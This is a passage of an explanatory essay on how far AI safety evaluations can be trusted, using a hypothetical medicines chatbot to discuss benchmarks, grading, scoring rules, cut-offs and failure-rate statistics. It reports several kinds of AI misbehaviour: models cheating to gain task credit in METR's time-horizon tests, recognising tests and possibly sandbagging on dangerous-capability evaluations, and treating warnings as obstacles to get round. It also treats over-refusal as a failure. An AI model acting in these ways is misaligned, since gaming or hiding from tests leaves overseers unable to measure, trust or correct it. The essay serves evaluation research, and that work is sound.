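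Anthropic makes the same argument about suicide and self-harm. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company considers declining to engage with someone in crisis to be a failure in itself. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model goes along with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. The medicines chatbot would need a limit on each rate, because a developer can improve one by letting the other get worse.

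In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests treating evaluations like any other experiment and asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. In her example, biologists find less of a certain protein in treated cells and report that the treatment suppresses its production. But the cells might be making as much protein as before and breaking it down faster. Similarly, a developer that reports a 99% refusal rate has measured how often the system refuses. To claim that patients are safe, the developer also has to show that the refusals were the right response.

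In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are fixed tests that researchers share to compare models. They surveyed the literature broadly and included benchmarks that contributed to efforts to prevent or mitigate harms from AI systems. They classified each one by hand according to the risks it covers, how it quantifies them and how its scores relate to the world.

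Only 79 of the benchmarks (38%) explicitly base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. The others' definitions may still be sensible, but a critic has nothing outside the benchmark to check them against. The medicines chatbot's certifier could avoid this problem by taking the definition of an overdose from a named reference book.

Yu and colleagues also describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" problem. Researchers use a set of prompts as a proxy for safety, then use a score as a proxy for the model's behaviour on those prompts, and each substitution loses information. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, users do not necessarily suffer half as much harm, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to harm.

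These percentages describe what researchers have published, so a benchmark that nobody uses counts as much as one that developers use to decide releases. Yu and colleagues say their exact counts indicate trends. The tests that do influence releases also have validity problems. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that tests of whether models help people make biological weapons arguably miss the physical bottlenecks that sceptics think would stop an amateur. Epoch AI concludes that these tests give no strong evidence that models can enable amateurs, but it still thinks Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards as a precaution, because the results made the danger plausible. A test can therefore justify precautions even when its validity is too poor to support certifying a system as safe.

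### Choosing situations and collecting answers

A man tells the medicines chatbot in his first message that he has kidney disease. Four messages later he asks what to take for a sore back, and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which can damage diseased kidneys further. Testers who asked the chatbot only the last question would mark the same answer as safe.

Yu and colleagues found that 143 of the 210 benchmarks (68%) rely on isolated, single-turn interactions, in which the model answers only one message. Anthropic worries that the lack of multi-turn testing also misses deliberate misuse, because people get harmful information out of a model by escalating gradually. A model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

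In longer tests, writers have to decide what the simulated patient says next based on what the chatbot has just said, so no two runs are alike. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford, told NPR that widening an evaluation from a model to a system, and then to several systems working together, adds more sources of variation to the result (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A certifier should still base the certificate on whole conversations, but can reasonably use single questions to catch faults in each weekly update.

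Testers also tend to look for harms they already know about. In the survey, 170 benchmarks (81%) cover only risks that the designers specified in advance, with fixed prompts to trigger them. Just two could reveal wholly unforeseen behaviour. Designers cannot list risks they did not foresee, but they can list what they chose to leave out, and they do so for only 72 benchmarks (34%). A certificate for the medicines chatbot might state that testers checked for overdoses and for interactions between prescription drugs, but not for interactions with herbal remedies. Such a sentence takes almost no effort to write, and it lets a herbalist or a pharmacist object to a specific omission.

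A language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a certain question 1 time in 20, testers who ask it once will probably see a safe reply. If they ask 20 times, they have a 64% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

Anthropic warns that results can also change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even on how testers arrange the options. A chatbot might pick the correct dose from a list of four but write the wrong one when a patient asks in her own words. The open-ended score is more relevant here because patients don't give the chatbot a list of answers.

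Anthropic runs some evaluations with the usual safeguards switched off to measure the model's baseline behaviour. This is the right method for a criterion about the model, but a product should be tested with its safeguards on, because its users will have them on. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact version, settings, instructions and dates of every test. Without such a record, a hospital cannot tell whether the chatbot it bought is the one that passed.

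### Grading and adding up

Pharmacists are expensive, so testers increasingly have another AI model grade the answers. Anthropic sensibly advises checking these graders against human experts, but a simple rate of agreement can be very misleading when dangerous answers are rare.

Suppose the chatbot gives 10 dangerous answers in 10,000 conversations, exactly 1 in 1,000. An AI grader catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 9,990 safe answers, which is about 50. Its labels match the pharmacists' 99.5% of the time, yet it reports 59 dangerous answers, almost six times the true number. A grader that labeled every answer safe would match the pharmacists even more often, 99.9% of the time, while missing all 10 dangerous answers. The certifier should have pharmacists recheck every flagged answer, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the grader missed.

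Subtler judgments are harder to automate. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental distress, and had a language model grade the responses. The model's grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items. Most disagreements arose where the expert inferred something the text did not state. An experienced pharmacist makes the same kind of inference when she notices that someone asking about "the most I can safely take" may be considering an overdose.

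Testers then have to combine the grades. Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. By that measure, a chatbot that gives 9 answers in 10,000 that would upset someone's stomach looks worse than one that gives 2 that would kill. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Medicine has scales that a certifier could adapt, such as the one trauma doctors use to classify injuries.

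Pass rates also hide how often each kind of question comes up in real life. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind.

The paper applies this formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model that refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. In a public collection of real conversations, about 5 in 10,000 queries concerned self-harm and about 14 in 10,000 were hateful or toxic. Multiplying these shares by the fraction of requests not refused gives roughly 1.1 and 6.9 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries, a sixfold difference in exposure between categories whose refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points.

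The correction is useful, but like the refusal test, it wrongly counts every answer as a harm and every refusal as a success. For the medicines chatbot, a certifier should replace (1 − refusal rate) with the rate of dangerous answers to that kind of question.

In the benchmark on teenagers, Yu and colleagues also estimate how many people each model reaches. In scenarios about suicide attempts, responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fell below the standard for "good" equally often, 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. These figures depend on rough guesses about usage, and Yu and colleagues stress that they are not counts of actual harm. Still, a certifier has to decide whether a product with 50 million users should have to meet a lower failure rate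 than one with 50,000.

### Three answers from one scoring rule

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon. It is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one counts the attempts in which the model cheated.

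Cheating here means getting credit for a task without doing it as the testers intended. An evaluator can count such an attempt as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. If a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, with 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 cases of cheating, the success rates under these rules are:

- 40 of 100, or 40%, if cheating is a failure
- 40 of 70, or 57%, if the evaluator leaves the cheating out
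- 70 of 100, or 70%, if cheating is a success.

Under the first rule, the model's success rate on tasks of this length is below 50%, so its time horizon is shorter than this length. Under the other two rules, its horizon is longer. A moderate difference in success rate can produce a large difference in time horizon. If a model's success rate falls by 10 percentage points each time the tasks double in length, a rule that adds 10 points to its success rate doubles its horizon.

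Each rule can suit some purpose. A customer who wants working software would count cheating as a failure, because she did not get what she asked for. A researcher who wants to know what the model can do honestly might exclude attempts that involved cheating, because they do not show whether it could have succeeded without cheating. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities might count them as successes, because getting around an obstacle also takes skill.

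A developer that had promised stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours would not have to add them at 11.3 hours, but at 71 it would be well past the threshold. If it chose the rule after seeing the results, it would in effect be deciding whether its promise applied. METR was right to publish all three values. It has also said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the gap between 71 and 270 hours matters less than the gap between either of them and 11.3.

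### Cut-offs that nobody has stated

The last step is to compare the score with a cut-off, but some developers publish scores without one. Anthropic asked teams of experts to work on difficult biology scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its 2026 models. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, an earlier model. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons.

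thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. It is a fair demand. If 30 working days would have been enough, or a feasibility score of 6, then critics could argue about those figures now, and the next model's results could contradict a claim that it is below the threshold. Without a figure, each model can be slightly more capable than the last and none need ever cross the line.

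Critics have long made this complaint. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, a forum post about an earlier generation of models, objected that OpenAI maintained its models gave novices no meaningful help even though o3 matched or beat human experts on most of its biology tests. The company did not say what results would have changed its mind. OpenAI has since improved, and the Astra system card states its cut-offs in advance, though it explains some of them poorly.

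A test can also become "saturated", which means that models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes a case from early 2026, when the company had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily do the jobs of Anthropic's entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were saturated, so it relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff members.

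The survey has some value because the staff know the work better than any outsider. But it measures what 16 employees believe about their employer's product, and they may differ about what "easily" means. A better measurement would be to give the model a random sample of real tasks that junior researchers had already finished, and have reviewers compare the results without knowing which were the model's.

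### Models that recognise a test

Every step so far assumes that a model behaves in a test much as it does in use. That assumption can fail when the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This is a problem of construct validity, because if the model then changes its behaviour, the test measures how it behaves under examination rather than in use.

Developers said in 2026 that they had not solved this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". The company also acknowledges that models might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on tests of dangerous capabilities, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

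A model that recognises a test can hide an ability by doing badly, but it cannot do well at a task beyond its ability unless it cheats. A high score on a properly supervised test of dangerous capabilities is therefore still good evidence of danger. A low score is weaker evidence of safety than it was when models could not recognise tests, and so is good behaviour in a test of conduct.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method in the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator reviews each transcript of an automated audit with tools that interpret the model's internal activity. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts,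 compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

These figures come from audits designed to provoke misbehaviour, so they may not apply to a plain question about aspirin. They also depend on how well the tools read the model's internal activity. cheema's main objection is that the card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

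Some algebra shows why the size matters. Let a be the share of test conversations in which the medicines chatbot recognises a test, r₁ its rate of dangerous answers in those conversations, and r₀ its rate in the rest. The testers measure

t = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀.

Patients experience r₀, the rate of dangerous answers when the chatbot doesn't recognise a test, if it never suspects a test when talking to them and if the test conversations it recognises are otherwise no riskier than the others. Suppose the testers measure an overall rate of 0.8 in 1,000, which is within the limit, and the chatbot recognises 40% of the tests. If it gives no dangerous answers in the tests it recognises, r₀ is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3 in 1,000, and it should fail. If its rate in those tests is 1.4 in 1,000, r₀ is (0.8 − 0.56)/0.6, or 0.4 in 1,000, and it passes comfortably. The testers can't tell which case they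 have from the 40% alone.

Models do not always behave better when they are aware of being watched. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which did a lot of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about how someone is evaluating them, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that what a model believes the test is about partly explains the gap. For example, a model that takes a warning for part of a puzzle may treat it as something to get round.

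OpenAI also found that models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore rank two models correctly while getting both of their rates wrong. Such a ranking gives some support to a developer's claim that a model is safer than its predecessor, although the comparison is less reliable if the new model recognises more of the tests. The ranking is much less useful to a certifier, who has to decide whether the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

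Anthropic was only "moderately confident" that its assessment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had not missed any tendencies that would increase the risk. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, thinks that current assessments do not strongly support developers' claims that their alignment tests are reliable. One of its researchers, Alex Mallen, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the test's specific settings. His caution seems right for agents that run software for hours, because testers have to simulate a whole working environment and one inconsistent detail can reveal to the agent that it is simulated.

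Developers are responding with more realistic tests. OpenAI has models continue real conversations with identifying details removed, and Anthropic bases some scenarios on transcripts of its own internal work. OpenAI warns that models get better at spotting artificial details, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may not seem realistic to the next.

The medicines chatbot is easier to test because its tests need only text. After a limited release, pharmacists could, with users' consent, grade a random sample of real conversations. These conversations would contain no sign of a test, and the certifier could compare their failure rate with the rate from the laboratory. A large gap in either direction would show that the laboratory test needed correcting. Nobody should wait for real cases when a model might help with a biological weapon, so certifiers will have to rely on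 imperfect tests and larger safety margins.

### Public criteria and secret questions

Publishing test questions opens a criterion to debate but can make it less testable. If a developer trains its chatbot on the published questions, either deliberately or because they were in text it collected from the internet, the score no longer measures how the chatbot answers patients, and a failure becomes harder to detect. But if the certifier keeps the questions secret, a doctor cannot point out that one of the "correct" answers gives a dose her hospital stopped using years ago.

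In February 2026 OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, during training, and that some of the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions. Keeping the benchmark secret would have reduced the first fault, but it could have kept outsiders from finding the second.

Developers also keep some material secret because it could help an attacker, as OpenAI's weapons scenarios could, or because it is commercially sensitive. Under the approach in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), outside evaluators see such material and share their evidence and reasoned conclusions. This helps other outsiders more than silence would, but they can debate only what the evaluators choose to explain.

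Certifiers have several ways to reduce the conflict, and each protects against something different.

| Remedy | What outsiders can debate | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public rules, private questions | Definitions, topics, marking scheme and cut-off | Training on the exact questions | The questions may not follow the rules |
| Pre-registration | The whole plan, before anyone knows the result | Choosing a scoring rule to suit the result | A bad plan stays bad |
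| Fresh questions each round, with old ones published | Every past question and answer | Secret errors that last for years | One round may be harder than the next |
| Testing developers' stated claims | The claims and the evaluators' verdicts | Vague assurances that no result could contradict | Developers may claim only what is easy to show |

By default, certifiers should publish the rules and keep the test questions private, as in a school exam. The certifier of the medicines chatbot could also publish some sample questions to check whether the developer trained the chatbot on them. If the chatbot gives dangerous answers to 0.2 in 1,000 published questions but 3 in 1,000 private ones of the same kind, the developer probably did.

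Outsiders would still have to trust that the private questions match the rules. A certifier can earn some of that trust with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that anyone can calculate from a file and that changes if someone alters the file. The certifier publishes the hash before the test and releases the questions a year later. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and confirm that these are the questions the certifier chose before the test.

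Pre-registration can help keep a certifier from choosing its counting rules after seeing the results. In medicine, researchers register the main question and analysis of a trial before it begins, as Hong and colleagues did for their trial with novices. A certifier could register how it will count doubtful answers, refusals and cheating. If a regulator had tied a rule to METR's time horizon, it would have needed to choose among the three ways of counting before anyone tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers sometimes discover a way of cheating that they had not imagined, so the plan should let them change the rule if they explain why and also publish the result under the original rule.

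Nessler and colleagues propose drawing new questions for each round from a published description of the domain. This would be the most useful approach for critics in the long run, but new questions are expensive, and a new set may happen to be easier than the last. To detect this, the certifier can reuse some secret questions from one round to the next and check whether earlier versions of the chatbot score the same on the old and new sets.

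In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, wants evaluators to verify or falsify developers' safety claims and publicly report their findings. This should weed out vague claims such as "the chatbot helps patients safely", but a modest claim could still pass easily. The public rules should therefore say which claims a certificate requires.

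A certifier could combine all of these for the medicines chatbot at a tolerable cost. It would register its plan in January, test the chatbot on 10,000 unpublished conversations in March, and publish them the next year, once it had written replacements. If pharmacists then found 30 wrong answer keys, the certifier could regrade the answers and see whether the chatbot would still have passed.

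## What a passed test can and cannot show

If the medicines chatbot gives no dangerous answers in a well-run test, what the certifier can conclude depends on how she worded the criterion. A few thousand safe conversations can support the claim that the chatbot answers dangerously in no more than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but no number of them can establish that it will never harm anyone.

### Why requirements accumulate

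Computer security has faced this problem for decades. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) starts from the premise that people want security to mean a bad outcome will never happen. A single break-in shows that a system was insecure, but a year without one does not show that the system is secure, because a break-in could still happen tomorrow.

Suppose someone claims that a countermeasure is necessary, for example that a secure account must have a password of more than six characters. Refuting this would require finding a secure account with a shorter password, which is impossible because nobody can observe that an account is secure. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a defender of longer passwords can always reply that Herley has been lucky so far.

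A single break-in to an account that used a countermeasure refutes the claim that the countermeasure is sufficient. Each new attack is therefore a reason to add a measure, but no observation is a reason to drop one, so mistaken requirements accumulate. Together they can become impossible to meet. For example, someone who follows the advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts has to remember 4,525 random bits, which Herley compares to memorising the first 1,362 places of pi.

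Herley argues that the weaker claim, that a measure improves security, is no easier to refute if equal outcomes with and without the measure don't count against it. For example, passengers on ships with lifeboats fare no better than other passengers until a ship sinks, but nobody concludes that lifeboats are useless.

Much of this also applies to AI. Suppose a patient dies after the chatbot fails to mention that a herbal remedy interferes with her medicine, and the certifier then requires a herbal warning in every answer. If "safe" means no patient will ever be harmed, no later evidence can show the warning is unnecessary. After ten such incidents, every answer may carry ten warnings, which patients will skip. The requirements may also conflict. "Refuse when in doubt" prevents some overdoses and "always answer in an emergency" prevents some deaths from delay, but a chatbot cannot follow both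 rules when it is in doubt during an emergency.

The argument fits dangerous capabilities especially well because, as OpenAI acknowledges in its framework, a round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

### Claims that evidence can refute

Herley acknowledges that his proof depends on the absence of a time limit. If the criterion is that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in at most 1 in 1,000 conversations with adults this March, the certifier can find out, within some margin of error, whether the chatbot meets it. She can also check the claim that the herbal warning is necessary for meeting the limit by removing the warning and testing the chatbot again. If it still passes, she has refuted the claim.

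As a partial solution, Herley proposes that whoever recommends a measure should state the conditions under which it would make an observable difference, and then accept equal outcomes under those conditions as evidence against it. The certifier could test the herbal warning by showing it in a random half of conversations. If the claim is that the warning cuts dangerous advice from 1 in 1,000 to 0.5 in 1,000, the test needs about 47,000 conversations in each half, by the formula for comparing two success rates in the trial with laboratory novices. A chatbot with 200,000 conversations a month has enough, but grading 94,000 would cost far more than printing the warning, so cheap requirements will probably stay whether or not they do any good.

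Stating in advance what would refute a claim also makes the claim clearer. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, use the example of the claim that no true Scotsman puts sugar in his porridge. Every Scotsman who takes it plain is counted as confirming the claim, and anyone who adds sugar is dismissed as not a true Scotsman. A developer could similarly announce that its chatbot is safe for responsible users, and decide after each accident that the user was irresponsible. Asking the developer to describe a responsible user whose injury would count against the claim soon reveals that no accident could refute it.

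Mathematical proof doesn't remove the need for such tests, because a proof applies only to its model of the system. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for its 8,700 lines of code and showed that it kept information confidential. Four years later, an attack called Spectre extracted secrets by measuring small differences in processor timing, which the proof had left out.

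Böhme concludes that security claims should develop through counterexamples. Researchers look for an attack that succeeds despite the guarantee, repair both the system and the method that missed the attack, and repeat. This suits AI, where nobody can list every failure in advance. But the procedure mostly corrects claims that existing defences are sufficient. It gives no reason to remove old defences, so a certifier who uses it will still accumulate requirements unless she also tests whether the old ones have any effect.

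### How many clean conversations are enough

If the chatbot's true rate of dangerous advice is p, and the test conversations are independent, the probability of seeing no dangerous answer in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a system gives no dangerous answers in 300 test conversations, the upper limit on its rate of dangerous answers, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by 300, or 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000, the certifier needs about 3,000 conversations with no dangerous answers.

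Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% describes how hard the test is for an unreliable system to pass. A chatbot whose failure rate is above 1 in 1,000 has at most a 5% chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a failure. A chatbot that passes does not necessarily have a 95% probability of meeting the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely it was to meet the limit before the test. The choice of 95% reflects a judgment about how bad a wrongful approval would be.

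A test that allows no failures also often fails good chatbots. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 2,000 conversations, half the permitted rate, would fail it 78% of the time. The certifier can allow a failure or two without making bad chatbots more likely to pass if she runs more conversations. In each row of the table, a chatbot exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing.

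| Dangerous answers allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5 in 1,000 | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% | 97% |

A developer confident of its product should therefore prefer the longer test.

The certifier has to choose the row before the test starts. Suppose she plans 3,000 conversations, sees one dangerous answer, and lets the developer continue to 4,740. A chatbot exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to almost 8%. Repeated attempts have a larger effect. If a developer submits ten slightly different versions, all exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Someone reading a certificate that mentions only the successful attempt would not know about the others.

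A chatbot can also fail the test without exceeding the limit. A chatbot at the limit would give about 3 dangerous answers in 3,000 conversations, and 7 or more only about 3% of the time. Seven or more dangerous answers are therefore good evidence that the chatbot exceeds the limit, and none is good evidence that it does not. Anything from 1 to 6 is inconclusive, and the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof, as it did with OpenAI's thresholds.

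Grading errors weaken a clean result. If graders miss a fifth of dangerous answers, 3,000 clean conversations show only that the rate the graders detect, 0.8 × p, is below 0.1%. The true rate, p, could then be as high as 0.125%, so the chatbot has not met the 0.1% limit. It would need about 3,750 clean conversations to pass. Even this assumes that the graders miss answers at random. If they consistently overlook one kind of mistake, such as a wrong dose for a child, more conversations will not reveal it.

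The formula is also valid only if the conversations are independent. If the 3,000 conversations are 300 questions in ten wordings each, and the chatbot handles all ten wordings of a question alike, the certifier has only 300 pieces of evidence and an upper limit of 1%. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let an assessor include doubts about independence in the calculation by stating how confident she is that one failure makes the next more or less likely.

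Poor records cause a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should brake. The monitor can brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should, but some logs record only that it made a mistake, not which kind. They found that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A chatbot's log that reads "4 errors in 50,000 conversations" has the same defect if an error could be either refusing a harmless request or recommending a fatal dose.

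### Ten runs on a cyber range

Evaluators of advanced models often have far fewer than 3,000 trials, because each trial is long and expensive. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether AI systems can carry out a complete attack on a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice. Models completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs in one set of results and in 6 of 10 in another.

An increase from 3 successes in 10 runs to 6 in 10 could be due to chance. The exact 95% interval for the success rate is 7% to 65% for the first result and 26% to 88% for the second, so any rate between 26% and 65% is compatible with both. If nine successes fell at random among twenty runs split into two sets of ten, the sets would differ by three or more successes 37% of the time. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 60% would take about 40 runs in each set.

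The same results are much stronger evidence that a model fails a criterion requiring it to be unable to complete the range. One genuine success is enough to show that, and either set of results is more than enough. Failure in all ten runs would have been much weaker evidence that the model meets the criterion. The upper limit for 0 of 10 is 26% (the 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few runs), so a model that never finished might still succeed one time in four, and an attacker could try again.

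### Failures too rare to test for

Under the 3/n rule, showing that a failure rate is very low takes a very large number of tests. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers software, such as an aircraft's flight controls, whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Software that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years on average for the first failure, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate.

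Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined the common shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears, plotting the falling failure rate, and extrapolating the trend. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six bugs. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure. AI developers who point to a falling rate of incidents rely on the same kind of extrapolation, with less reason to expect the trend to continue.

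Bev Littlewood, a software reliability specialist whom Butler and Finelli quote, added that even if a system had achieved such reliability, nobody could become sure of it in an acceptable time. He and Lorenzo Strigini wrote the standard treatment of the problem in the early 1990s.

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that its death rate is no higher. Some of the other claims Kalra and Paddock considered would take hundreds of billions of miles to support. They concluded that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive these distances, and that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence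 about deaths and injuries.

More frequent harms are easier to test for. RAND reports 78 injuries and 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles in 2015, so about 4 million miles without an injury would support the claim that a fleet injures people no more often than human drivers do. But a car could avoid minor collisions in town and still be unusually deadly on motorways. Likewise, the certifier of a chatbot can measure wrong doses much more easily than deaths, but she should not assume that the two rise and fall together.

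### What earlier evidence can add

Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats the test drive as the only evidence. Engineers usually have other evidence, such as thorough verification of a simple backup system or a good record with similar products. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Few people can justify one, and when the test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the details they made up.

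Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor states only how confident she is, before the test, that the system meets an ambitious engineering goal. Call her confidence θ and the goal ε. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method picks the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. After n clean trials, this worst case puts all her confidence exactly at ε and all her doubt just above the limit p, where an unacceptable system is hardest to detect. Her confidence that the system meets the limit is then at least

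θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the chatbot's developer aims for 1 dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations and the limit is 1 in 1,000. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the developer has met its goal needs about 830 conversations without a dangerous answer to become 95% confident that the chatbot meets the limit. She needs about 3,270 if she starts out 50% confident, and about 5,700 if she starts out 10% confident.

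For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues find that the 275 million miles falls to 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the design is 100 times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million with 10% prior confidence.

Under the conservative method, if the assessor has stated her confidence only in a goal of 1 in 10,000, no number of conversations without a failure will support a stricter limit. Failures also increase the amount of testing needed. Claiming a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths in testing takes about 5 billion miles under the classical method. It takes about 79 billion under the conservative one, even if the assessor began 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than people, because the deaths count heavily against that belief.

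The 90% should be justified, because it determines whether the chatbot needs 830 conversations or several thousand. A good justification might be that a separate program checks every dose against a published table, that engineers have verified this program completely, and that nine out of ten earlier products with such a check met the goal. Saying that the team is very experienced is a bad justification. Certifiers could publish the result for several values of θ, so that readers who trust the developer less can see what they should conclude.

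Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior depends on the question. The prior that is most pessimistic about whether a system meets its limit is not the most pessimistic about its expected failure rate. An assessor who uses that prior to estimate the expected failure rate will err on the optimistic side while believing she has been careful.

### When users, conditions or the system change

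All this arithmetic assumes that the future resembles the test. In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini accepts Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but notes that it assumes neither the car nor the way people use it will change. A chatbot that behaves differently when it detects a test violates this assumption from the start.

A system that passed a test can still fail when users adapt, as a would-be poisoner does by rephrasing his question. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker who automates 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who learns from his failures will do better. Böhme adds that security depends on incentives, since a system may look secure only because nobody has yet had a good reason to attack it. If a chatbot with few users gets through its first year without incident, that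 is weak evidence that it will be safe in its second year with millions of users.

Conditions can also change when the mix of users does, even if the chatbot and each user stay the same. In the earlier example, the chatbot's rate of dangerous advice was 0.5 in 1,000 with adults and 8 in 1,000 with parents, and it failed because parents held a tenth of the conversations. If parents hold only a twentieth in summer, the overall rate is about 0.88 in 1,000 and the chatbot passes. If many children then have fevers in winter, more parents could use the chatbot and push the rate back over the limit. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe this as a general difficulty for systems in open environments, where new conditions arise that the designers never considered.

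Updates are the hardest practical problem because developers make them constantly. Under the strict rule in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a claim about reliability only if testers used the same version of the software. For a chatbot with weekly updates, this would mean 3,000 new test conversations every week. Treating every update as harmless, on the other hand, would let a developer sell a different product from the one that was certified.

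Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use an old version's driving record as evidence about a new version. Zhao and colleagues suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to certify the old version given 90% prior confidence in its design. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version needed because the assessor has no direct confidence in the new design. She trusts it only by comparison with the old one, and she has a 20% doubt about the comparison.

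Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the approach to an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, difficult situations make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, which they take to justify 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. For a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 scenarios, completing 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaces only about 120 summer ones, so the old evidence is worth keeping but most of the evidence has to be new. They leave software updates combined with changes in conditions to future work.

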